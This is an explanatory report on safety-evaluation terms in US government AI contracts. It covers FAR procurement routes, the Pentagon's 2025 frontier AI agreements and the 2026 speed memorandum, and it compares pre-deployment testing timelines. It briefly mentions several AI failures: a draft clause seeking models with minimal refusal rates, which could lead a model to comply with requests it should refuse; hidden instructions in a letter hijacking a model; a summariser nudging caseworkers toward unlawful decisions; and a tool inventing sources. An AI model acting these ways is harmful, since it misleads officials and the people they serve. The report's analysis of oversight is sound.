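# Contract terms for safety evaluation in government procurement of AI systems

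## How a government contract for AI works

Safety evaluation terms in a government contract determine whether anyone tests an AI system for dangerous, unreliable or unlawful behaviour before officials or soldiers use it. This testing is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. Governments build some of their AI systems themselves, but they mostly buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from companies that sell much the same product to everyone else. The contract sets what the company supplies, the delivery date, the price, and what the buyer can check first. An agency may be required by a policy memorandum to be careful with AI, but the supplier has no duty to meet that requirement unless it is also in the contract.

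The US federal government spent about $834 billion on contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *Flag On The Field*, a March 2026 overview of federal AI purchasing rules by the law firm McCarter & English. Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the FAR Council, the interagency body in charge of it, is completely rewriting. The Council began in 2025 by posting model class deviations. A class deviation is an approved departure from the regulation for a whole class of contracts, and agencies can use it before formal rulemaking. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the start of formal rulemaking in June 2026. By late September the Council had issued eight of 12 proposed rules, and virtually all agencies had adopted the deviation text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).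 An agency buying AI at the end of 2026 therefore works mainly from the new text, although the older regulation is still on the books.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a benefits agency wants a language model to summarise letters from claimants. The office that needs the tool writes the requirement. Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, which covers quality assurance, that office must also specify any inspection and testing in the contract. So the first decision about safety testing falls to people who may know benefits law far better than they know AI.

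The contracting officer, who has authority to sign, change and end the contract, turns the requirement into a solicitation, which invites suppliers to make offers. The solicitation must include the quality requirements and how the agency will choose a winner. It is also the natural place for a test condition, a term that blocks delivery, payment, production or use until the system passes a named test. If the solicitation omits one, the agency must bargain for it later with a company that already holds the contract.

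Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer compares the offers. For most commercial purchases, Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* text treats technical capability, price and past performance as sufficient grounds for comparison and requires no predetermined subfactors. For emerging technology, past performance should include experience in the commercial market. An agency could count the results of a safety test under technical capability, although nothing in Part 12 prompts it to do so.

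The supplier then delivers the system, all at once or in stages. Larger contracts often divide the work by milestones, which are events, such as a demonstration or a delivery, that payment or the next phase depends on. When the supplier tenders the system (offers it as finished), the agency can test it. Part 46 generally requires agencies to do their quality assurance before acceptance, and it forbids contracts that would prevent the government from inspecting.

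Acceptance is the buyer's formal statement that what the supplier delivered meets the contract. The contracting officer is responsible for it, though another office may be assigned the task. On acceptance, ownership of goods passes to the buyer, payment falls due, and the buyer's remedies become more limited. The contract can set acceptance before, at or after delivery, so the parties can place it at the end of a trial period. An evaluation window is a trial period with a minimum length fixed in the contract, during which the buyer can test a system before having to rely on it.

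Before the benefits office can run the model on government networks, a different official normally has to grant an authorization to operate, a decision that the security risk is acceptable. Soon after the model enters use, the supplier will want to replace it with a newer version, called a successor model. The contract determines whether the agency can then demand notice, a new test, or a period with both versions running. At closeout, the agency settles the last payments and closes the file. Under OMB guidance, as McCarter & English describe it, agencies are to secure in the contract sufficient rights to government data and to any improvements in it, partly to avoid dependence on one vendor. Those rights need to be in the signed terms because a departing supplier has little reason to grant them.

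### The main US routes

That sequence holds for nearly every purchase, but the agency's choice of legal route decides which rules apply along the way.

An ordinary FAR contract gives the government the most control. The contracting officer inserts a standard inspection clause suited to the type of contract. Part 46 also allows tests that only the government performs, for example where they need special equipment, and inspection at the supplier's plant during production. It calls for higher-level quality standards for complex or critical items. Its description of a complex item fits a language model rather well, because the relevant qualities are "not wholly visible in the end item" and the buyer has to establish them through tests and controls at several stages.

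Few purchases of language models will take that route, however, because agencies must buy commercial products and services whenever these meet their needs. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarizes commercial products as generally being of a type that the public customarily uses and that companies have sold or offered to the public, and says that minor modifications for the government do not change their status. A chatbot subscription easily meets this definition. Part 12 governs such purchases and prevails over the rest of the FAR wherever the two conflict. It exempts the supplier from the government's cost accounting standards and, as far as practicable, lets the supplier's existing quality system replace government inspection before tender. The rule is stronger for commercial services, where the agency is to rely on the contractor for all testing needed before tender.

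Under the commercial route, an agency takes software under the licence that the supplier customarily gives the public, so far as that licence is lawful and meets the government's needs. The agency generally cannot require technical information that the supplier does not customarily provide, so a company that keeps its internal test results from ordinary customers can also keep them from the government unless it agrees to share them. Agencies also may not add clauses beyond the prescribed ones without a deviation or an instruction in their own supplement to the FAR, so a contracting officer who wants a new standard clause on model testing needs permission from higher up.

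Placement matters as well. The standard commercial clause, *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), ranks the parts of a contract in case they conflict. The schedule of supplies and services comes first, addenda such as software licences come fourth, and the specification comes ninth and last. If an agency writes a test into the specification and the supplier's licence restricts such testing, the licence wins. The same test would prevail if it stood in the schedule. (The overhaul has changed the lettering of this clause, so newer contracts may carry somewhat different wording.)

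Within the commercial route, an agency can save considerable work by ordering under a General Services Administration (GSA) schedule. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, signs long-running contracts with many suppliers, and other agencies place orders against them. Part 12 directs agencies to such existing government-wide contracts before they start a purchase of their own. The ordering agency may rely on GSA's finding that the supplier is responsible, as LexBlog's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* (2025) explains. That finding concerns whether the company is a fit and capable contractor, and GSA may have made it without testing the model. The rules for placing orders are also moving out of the FAR and into GSA's own regulation, which gives more weight to anything GSA writes into its contracts, including its clause on language models.

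The last route leaves the FAR almost entirely. An other transaction agreement is a US agreement, often for a prototype, that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) used it for its 2025 agreements with AI companies. The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, defines a prototype broadly enough to include a pilot or a new defence use of commercial technology. At least one of four conditions must hold:

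- a company that does little traditional defence business, or a nonprofit research institution, takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or such nontraditional companies;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

As amended through December 2024, the statute requires a written determination for prototype projects expected to cost more than $100 million, and 30 days' notice to Congress for those above $500 million. Procurement ethics rules still apply, and agreements above $5 million must normally give Congress's auditor access to records. The standard clauses on inspection, acceptance and termination do not apply automatically, so the parties negotiate their own terms on these subjects. The Pentagon can therefore include a demanding safety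 test without needing permission to depart from the FAR, but it can also sign an agreement with no test.

When a prototype project ends, the Pentagon may award the participants a production contract without new competition if it chose them competitively and they "successfully completed" the project. The statute leaves that judgement to the department and sets no test for it. The agreement's definition of success is therefore the only technical requirement a system must meet to move from pilot to wide use.

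### What the buyer can do when something is wrong

The first remedy is to refuse acceptance. Under Part 46, contracting officers should reject work that does not conform to the contract. Ordinarily, the supplier first gets a chance to correct the work at its own expense within the delivery schedule. The most serious kind of defect, a critical nonconformance, is one likely to create hazardous conditions for the people who use or depend on the product, or to prevent a vital agency mission. The contracting officer can accept work even with a critical nonconformance, for reasons such as urgency, but must first consider technical advice that the item is safe to use and will perform its intended purpose.

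All of this depends on nonconformance, meaning the product's failure to meet the terms of the contract. A model that gives dangerous advice still conforms if no term in the contract concerns dangerous advice. The agency could fall back on the commercial clause's general warranty that the product is fit for the purpose the contract describes, but it would then have to argue about what fitness means after a problem had occurred. The agency can avoid that argument if the contract specifies a test and a pass mark.

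An agency that refuses acceptance can withhold payment, because the commercial clause obliges the government to pay for items it has accepted. Under conditional acceptance, the agency takes an incomplete or defective product and the supplier must correct it by a set date. Under Part 46, officers should then withhold at least the estimated cost of the correction plus the related profit.

An agency that is slow to reject a delivery weakens its position, because the law may treat its silence as acceptance. The version of the commercial clause for work paid by the hour presumes acceptance 60 days after delivery. The basic version sets no fixed deadline and requires only that the government use its post-acceptance rights within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. Without an express warranty, the basic version also shields the supplier from liability for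 consequential damage caused by defects in accepted items.

Under Part 12, the contracting officer must send the supplier a formal warning, called a notice to cure, before terminating a commercial contract for cause, unless the cause is late delivery. If the supplier does not fix the problem, the government can terminate and owes nothing for work it has not accepted. The government can also terminate for its own convenience, even if the supplier is not at fault, but it must then pay for the share of the work already done and the reasonable costs of stopping. If a termination for cause turns out to be unjustified, it becomes a termination for convenience, so the agency owes those payments but does not have to keep the product.

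Suspension is the least developed remedy for a commercial AI service. Many ordinary contracts contain a stop-work clause, under which the contracting officer can halt work for 90 days, or longer if the supplier agrees. The standard commercial clause has no such paragraph. An agency that sees alarming output from its model can tell staff to stop using it, but unless the contract provides for a pause, the subscription fee may keep running while the agency investigates. (Suspension also has a second meaning in US procurement, a temporary bar on a company's receiving new federal contracts, which is a far heavier measure.)

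### Security authorization, performance testing and safety evaluation

An agency can refuse a product only based on a check that somebody has made, and people discussing government AI often treat one check as a substitute for another.

Security authorization is about protecting networks and data. The official who grants an authorization to operate weighs whether outsiders could steal or corrupt information or take the system down. The contract supports this by placing security duties on the supplier. McCarter & English count 15 basic controls for ordinary federal contractors and 110 for those that handle sensitive defence information. Authorization takes three to six months or longer across the US Army, Navy and Air Force, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper. Yet when the Pentagon chooses a supplier, a primary factor is whether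 the supplier enables deployment of its latest models within 30 days of public release (the 30-day model criterion).

Performance testing checks whether the system does its job. For the benefits agency, that would mean measuring how often the summaries leave out a material fact. The contract can set required error rates and availability in a service level agreement. It is also good practice to test on new data, since a model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones. Pentagon test policy, as Courtney reports it, requires government test data to be independent of the data the contractor used to train the model.

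Safety evaluation covers the harm a system might do, including when it works as advertised. The summarising model could run on a secure network and capture 98 per cent of material facts, and still nudge caseworkers towards refusing claims on unlawful grounds. Neither the security review nor the accuracy test would necessarily reveal this. The three categories overlap. Hidden instructions in a claimant's letter that take control of the model are both a security problem and a safety problem, and unreliability often makes a model dangerous. An assurance case can bring the evidence together in a structured argument, based on test results, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular range of uses. But Courtney finds that each service sets its own standard of evidence for such arguments and need not give any weight to another's.

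The checks also differ in who is responsible for them. A designated official is responsible for security authorization, and the contracting officer is responsible for acceptance against the contract's performance terms. Part 46 does not assign anyone to evaluate the safety of an AI model as such. It requires advice that an item is safe to use only when the item has already failed another term of the contract.

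### A product that changes after acceptance

The FAR models a purchase as an object that arrives, passes inspection and then does not change. When an agency uses a language model over a network, the supplier keeps the model on its own or a cloud company's computers, and the agency sends and receives text without taking ownership of the model. The FAR also covers services, and the agency can approve the service each month. But approval in March is poor evidence that the service is acceptable in April if the supplier has replaced the model in between.

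The commercial clause is a poor fit for a supplier replacing one model with another. Both sides must agree in writing to change the contract's terms, but a new model may not change any of them. If the contract promises access to the supplier's current model, the supplier can replace the version the agency tested with one the agency has not tested and still comply fully. The clause also requires the government to exercise its post-acceptance rights before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect itself caused the change. That is sensible for a generator that the buyer has since rebuilt. With a hosted model, the supplier makes the change, perhaps before the agency has finished investigating a fault, and the agency may no longer be able to access the old version to reproduce the fault.

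Careful drafting can fix much of this. A contract can name the version it covers, treat each successor model as a new tender that needs its own acceptance, or keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one. Part 46 also permits warranties that run for a stated time after acceptance. The factors it lists for deciding whether to include one include the difficulty of finding defects before acceptance and the potential harm to the government, both of which fit AI systems well. Warranties are optional, though, and on the commercial route the agency is to use the supplier's existing warranty as far as it can.

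## Milestones, payments and delivery dates in defence AI contracts

A right to test a successor model helps the buyer only if the timetable leaves enough time for testing. Defence AI contracts contain several kinds of date, some much more binding than others. The completion date in a public notice is usually an estimate. A payment date can determine whether the supplier is paid, and a judgement of "success" at the end of a prototype can determine whether the whole military gets the product.

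### How a date becomes binding

The Pentagon publishes short notices of its larger contracts, with the value and the expected completion date. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists a $34.4 million order for 31 sets of bomb racks for the P-8A patrol aircraft, which the manufacturer, L3Harris, expects to finish in March 2030. An inspector can then count the racks and measure them against a drawing. On the same page, three AI companies agree to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" by July 2026, frontier AI being the most advanced general-purpose models. Capabilities cannot be counted, so the date is only as informative as the agreement's description of what the supplier must have done by then.

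The AI agreements are fixed-amount agreements, in which the parties set the price in advance and the supplier bears any overrun. Such agreements typically divide the price among milestones, and the government pays a set sum when the supplier completes each one. The official who approves the payment only has to check whether the milestone event took place as described.

Suppose a supplier is building a tool that sorts intelligence reports and is due $500,000 for a demonstration in month six. If the milestone is "demonstrate the tool to users", the supplier earns the money by holding the demonstration, even if the tool invents a source during it. The parties could instead require the tool to process 1,000 reports chosen by the government with no more than two invented sources. The date and payment would stay the same, but a supplier that failed the test would have a $500,000 incentive to fix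 the fault. However, the supplier will want a higher price for the added risk and will argue about which reports are fair to use in the test.

The period of performance is the time in which the supplier may do the work. The agreement lapses when this period ends unless the parties extend it, which they can do by a simple amendment. Many contracts also contain options, which let the government extend the work for a further period on terms already agreed. For example, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a one-year consulting contract, partly for AI applications in contract administration, with three option periods, and reports that the government has exercised the second option year for about $5.8 million.

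The point at which an option comes up is a good time for a safety test because the government can decline the option without proving that the supplier did anything wrong, and without making the payments that follow a termination for convenience. But the government alone decides whether to exercise the option, so a retest before each option year happens only if someone on the government's side insists on one.

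### Who decides that a prototype succeeded

The largest reward in a prototype agreement usually comes after the last milestone, when the government can award a production contract without a new competition if the project succeeded.

The June 2025 notices include a Navy award of up to $96.1 million to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy used the exception for production that follows a prototype. It awarded the work by letter contract, which lets the company start before the parties have agreed the final terms, and committed $30.4 million at once. A safety test that the prototype agreement left out will be harder to obtain in the production contract, because the buyer has already picked its supplier, the competitors have gone and work is under way.

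*Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, explains that contracting officials tailor each of these agreements. An agreements officer, a programme office and a supplier therefore negotiate the definition of success. They might define it as 10,000 regular users within six months, which a tool could achieve without anyone measuring how often it misled those users. If they also required the tool to pass a safety evaluation by a team outside the programme, the same tool could fail. The statute allows both definitions, but a programme office whose superiors judge it by adoption has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

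A reasonable argument for leaving safety out of the early stages is that people build prototypes to find out what works, and a demanding test at the start could end work on an idea that later versions would have made safe. The AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* acknowledges that some experimental and research contracts might not require testing or risk assessment. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, nevertheless considers such checks exceedingly necessary for the Pentagon's frontier AI awards, because the department announced them as a response to critical national security challenges. The parties can accommodate both positions by leaving the experimental phase fairly free and making a safety test at its end part of the definition of success, before anyone relies on the system.

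### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a task of several steps with limited supervision. The Pentagon had published OpenAI's award a month earlier. (The contract notices list a company called AIQ Phase where one would expect xAI. Since CDAO named only four companies, AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI holds its agreement.)

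All four are fixed-amount prototype agreements under the other transaction authority. The Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 for each at award. That is one per cent of the ceiling, which is the most the Pentagon may spend and does not guarantee the company any payment. By March 31, 2026, the recorded value of OpenAI's award had grown by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards. According to the public figures, the Pentagon still held nearly all the money it might eventually spend, and it could have made any further payment conditional on a test.

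The announced completion dates were estimates, so officials had little reason to rush a safety evaluation to meet them. The official notices give July 2026 for all four agreements, and Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted OpenAI's short schedule with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which spread their headline value over several years and sometimes a decade. But Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement, and as early as August 2025 HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* listed July 14, 2027 as the end of Anthropic's period of performance. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* gave the same date for AIQ Phase. OpenAI's end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

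HigherGov also classifies the OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase awards as competed. If that is right, these companies have already met one of the two conditions for receiving a production contract without a new competition, and the remaining condition is "success".

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives more detail on what the companies must do in return, drawing on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a records lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that improve military advantage, usefulness or decision-making. They must also give the Pentagon access to their best models, briefings on how those models perform, tabletop exercises (simulated scenarios that participants talk through) and feedback on its AI strategy. Google was to lead seminars on responsible deployment.

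The item closest to safety evaluation is "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies help the Pentagon anticipate the dangers of their next models. This could be valuable because a supplier knows things about an unreleased model that outsiders cannot. But a forecast cannot be passed or failed, so the supplier fulfils the obligation by giving the briefing, however alarming its content, and the quoted terms do not oblige the Pentagon to act on it. Khlaaf told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far been light on evidence, and that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. This is a strong reason not to rely on forecasts alone, but a weaker reason not to receive them if the government also runs its own tests.

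Another provision could make those tests less useful. The Pentagon may give the companies benchmark datasets (standard sets of test questions) for military uses. These help a company improve its model for the Pentagon, but if the company trains on the questions, they are no longer a good test. The Pentagon therefore needs a second set that it keeps private.

### What the amendments changed

The parties have amended the agreements since 2025, and later versions contain additional deliverables. The government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

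On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment, now partly public, that permits the use of its services across the military's classified networks and places company engineers with military units to help staff use them. The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the difference may mean little.

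An earlier version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, shows why the purpose of a test matters. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a deliverable for the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models". The agreement defined these as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom decline a request.

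OpenAI says this was a draft, and that it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson says the phrase appears in no active OpenAI contract. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, told The Intercept hours later to disregard that, and eventually said it was not the final text. OpenAI and the Pentagon had signed a separate page on February 6 agreeing to a version with that number. Since both parties deny the phrase on the record, it is probably absent from the final agreement. The February 27 amendment keeps the heading about testing, but the text beneath it is redacted, so the public does not know what OpenAI now has to test for.

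The draft did not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. A military has good reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that will not discuss weapons is of little use to it. But a supplier working to this text could improve its results by making the model comply with more requests, including some that it ought to refuse. A contract can therefore explicitly provide for testing and evaluation while omitting safety, or even encourage suppliers to make a model less safe.

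HigherGov still listed OpenAI's award as a prototype agreement at the end of March 2026, a month after the February amendment in which the company agreed to deployment across classified networks. A system can apparently reach wide use through an amendment, without the Pentagon first declaring the prototype a success and awarding a production contract. If so, a safety test that applies only at the move to production may come too late. The parties would also need to make the test a condition of any amendment that adds networks or many more users.

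Anthropic's negotiations over a similar amendment broke down in a dispute about permitted uses. Google, OpenAI and xAI soon reached agreements, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his company's deal "definitely rushed".

### What is still not public

Neither of The Intercept's articles quotes a payment schedule or a definition of a successful prototype, the two terms that would show whether payment depends on a safety result. OpenAI published some clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, including a limit on surveillance of Americans, but a limit on use does not specify how the Pentagon tests the model.

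Other transaction agreements contribute to the secrecy. The journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that they do not have to appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main spending website. The older database that did list them has been phasing out anonymous access. Newer deals are even harder to examine. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put the technology of eight companies on classified systems: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had given virtually no details of the contracts.

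Some secrecy is justified because a published list of a military model's weaknesses would help an adversary. The Pentagon could still disclose that a test exists, who runs it and whether payment depends on it, without releasing the questions or the results.

### The January 2026 memorandum

While these agreements were running, the Pentagon's leadership set a much faster pace for the whole department. The AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, 2026 is an order from Secretary Pete Hegseth to his own officials, so it binds suppliers only through their contracts. Its main deadlines were:

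- within 30 days, each military department, combatant command and defence agency was to name at least three AI projects to speed up;
- within 90 days, CDAO was to set benchmarks for model "objectivity" as a purchasing criterion;
- within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to include language permitting any lawful use;
- within six months, by July 9, 2026, seven "pace-setting projects" were to hold their first demonstrations.

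The seven projects range from GenAI.mil, which offers chatbots to the department's three million personnel, to software agents for battle management, including the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Each has a single accountable leader, who must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The first demonstrations were to involve the units that would take over the system, which is better than a demonstration by the developer alone. But the order does not specify what result a demonstration must achieve, so a project could meet the July date with a system that performed badly.

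Hegseth also told CDAO to measure how quickly projects deploy and update their systems, and to rank the wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its mission impact. C. Todd Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that, in a speech on January 12, Hegseth gave CDAO 30 days to define the speed measures and said they would become benchmarks for programmes across the department. None of these measures is explicitly about safety. CDAO could count harmful errors as part of mission impact, but if it doesn't, a programme leader who delays a release to investigate a fault loses on speed and gains nothing on the other measures.

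The 30-day model criterion appears under the heading "AI Model Parity". CDAO is to arrange with suppliers a rhythm of delivery that "enables" deployment of their newest models within 30 days of release to the public. The memorandum makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for buying models in future. The wording leaves more room than summaries of it suggest. It asks whether a supplier makes rapid deployment possible, and does not order the department to deploy every new model by day 30. The clock starts on a date that the supplier chooses, so a company could give the government a model for testing weeks before releasing it to the public and still meet the criterion. (How much testing fits into 30 days is a separate matter.)

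The criterion will still influence suppliers. Of two otherwise equal companies, the one that delays its government version for two months of extra checks after public release will score worse. In its early 2026 alert *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight advised contractors that the memorandum may give the pace of updates more weight in the choice of supplier. The firm expected the memorandum's directives to appear in solicitations, evaluation criteria and contract terms, and to create tension with the safety guardrails common in commercial AI.

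Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with security authorization and contracting. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. It can therefore probably waive requirements in the Pentagon's own manual on testing AI systems, including the rule on independent test data. It cannot waive the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which orders the department to develop a framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures.

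Courtney makes the opposite criticism, that the board will not make the department fast enough. The board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise, and it creates no standing way for one service to accept a model that another has cleared. This weakness has some merit for safety, because a test stays in force until someone asks the board to remove it.

A test in a departmental manual has become less secure than one in a signed agreement, because the board can lift the manual's requirement for the officials concerned. If the test is also a condition of payment, dropping it means someone has to amend the agreement or give up the government's right under it, which leaves a record of who made the decision.

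### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth's central claim is that military AI is a race in which the side that learns faster wins. An advantage in software may not last long, because the opponent adapts. A force that takes a year to approve an update will be fighting with tools its enemy has already studied. On this view, delays for testing also harm soldiers, who go without better tools, but this harm is harder to see because test reports don't record it. This is why Hegseth described barriers to testing, authorization and contracting in his speech as "operational risks".

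The department's record gives this some support. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, a defence analyst's commentary, reports that Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its cloud for top-secret work. The public had far newer models by then. The commentary also notes that the memorandum was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in about four years, which may explain the named leaders and monthly reports. Without a deadline, a review can continue indefinitely, and officials seldom face consequences for not approving a product.

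Faster delivery could also improve safety. Hegseth wrote that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If a new version makes fewer mistakes, staff keep using the more error-prone one for as long as testing lasts. Early use in the field can reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss, and Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days. He also ordered programme managers to insist on modular systems, whose parts other companies can replace. That should help the Pentagon drop an unsafe model quickly, which is difficult when a whole system depends on one supplier.

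He concluded from this that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model does what people intend. His arguments do not support this as a general rule. It is plausible for a chatbot that drafts routine letters, which a person can read and correct, but much less so for an agent that helps to select targets, where operators may learn of an error only after someone has died. Yet the 30-day criterion is the same for both. The Pentagon can also check the claim that a newer model is more reliable only by testing that model against the old one on the Pentagon's own tasks. The case for speed is a good reason to make tests short, prepare them in advance and demand a prompt decision, but not to skip them.

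The department has also struggled to keep to its own timetable. In the January speech, Hegseth promised that xAI's model Grok would join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil "later this month". Officials announced its arrival, together with ChatGPT, on August 31, according to Brandi Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Adding a new supplier is a bigger job than updating a model already in use, so this does not show that the 30-day criterion is unworkable. The delay left seven more months in which someone could have evaluated Grok for military use, but an accidental delay is no substitute for an evaluation window because nobody can plan a test around it.

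## How long evaluation takes and what a deadline leaves

To plan a test, an agency has to know how many days it will have. Evaluation gets only the time that other work leaves, so the agency cannot work out that number from a delivery date.

### The time budget

The calculation is a subtraction:

**days for evaluation = deadline − installation − security authorization − repair with retesting**

The formula counts calendar days and assumes that the steps happen one after another. Suppose an agency wants its staff to be using a model within 30 days of the supplier releasing it to the public, the period in the Pentagon's model criterion. Suppose also, for illustration, that installing the model on the government's network takes four days and the security official needs ten. If the model passes every test on the first attempt, the evaluators have 16 days, or about 11 working days.

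If the model fails one test, the supplier takes seven days to fix the fault and the evaluators take three to repeat the test, which leaves six of the 16 days for the original evaluation. The agency can't know on day 1 whether anything will fail, so it should plan for six. If the evaluators use all 16 days and find a serious fault on the last one, the agency must either miss its date or put a faulty model into use.

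An agency can gain time by testing the model before its public release or by running the security review at the same time as the evaluation.

| Case | Days from first access to deadline | Installation | Security review | Repair and retest | Left for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fails | 30 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| One failed test | 30 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Access three weeks before release | 51 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 37 |
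| Security review in parallel | 30 | 4 | 0 (runs alongside) | 0 | 26 |
| Early access, parallel review and one failed test | 51 | 4 | 0 (runs alongside) | 10 | 37 |

Early access gives evaluators 21 extra days, all before the model is on the government's network. Evaluators can use those days only for tests that work on the supplier's computers.

The security figure is optimistic. With an authorization of three months, the low end of the range that Courtney gives for the military services, the first row of the table comes to minus 64 days. Running the review in parallel wouldn't help in that case, because the review alone outlasts the deadline. The Army's approval for its office network also does not cover disconnected devices in the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. Courtney suggests authorizing a whole platform, such as GenAI.mil, instead of each model on it. That could cut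 the security step for a successor model to days, but security officials would look less closely at the model itself, which would make a separate safety evaluation more important.

Ten days for a repair may be optimistic too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the development and release of its GPT-6 Astra model over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. If a repair took four weeks, the 30-day budget would be 12 days short before any testing.

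When a contract sets an evaluation window, unexpectedly long installation or repair delays first use instead of shortening the evaluation.

### How long evaluations have taken

The best public record of evaluation times concerns outside groups that test models for the developers, usually just before launch. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long these groups had access to models, based on evaluators' reports and on system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests. Miclchen compiled the list with help from an AI model and advises readers to check the originals. The groups include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation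 (CAISI). The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Evaluator | Model and launch | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days |
| METR | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| METR | GPT-5, August 2025 | three weeks |
| Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | less than a week |
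| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | one week, with at least two to three days of attack testing |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | one week |
| SecureBio (biological risks) | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days |
| Four private attack-testing firms | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | more than a month |

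Outside evaluators commonly have about a week with a model, but the known cases may not be typical, since many developers do not disclose how long outsiders had. Evaluators may also work for less time than they have access. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release but spent three weeks on the evaluation. A group may also receive an early version that differs from the one the public gets.

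Two documents from 2025 give longer periods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and the AEF-1 standard for evaluators describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, which leaves two days of a 30-day deadline for everything else. But this period is meant for a broad assessment of a powerful model. An agency that only wants to check whether an updated system still summarises letters properly needs much less time.

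Testing before launch had become shorter by early 2025. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, whereas METR had a week with a version of GPT-4.5. Since then the trend has been mixed. UK AISI had the shortest period in the table, three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the four firms testing GPT-5.6 had the longest a few months later. OpenAI considered GPT-5.6 highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, and it also delayed Astra over cybersecurity. The longer periods may therefore reflect alarm about particular dangers more than a general change of practice. If so, a supplier might still allow only a few days for a model that causes less alarm.

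A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

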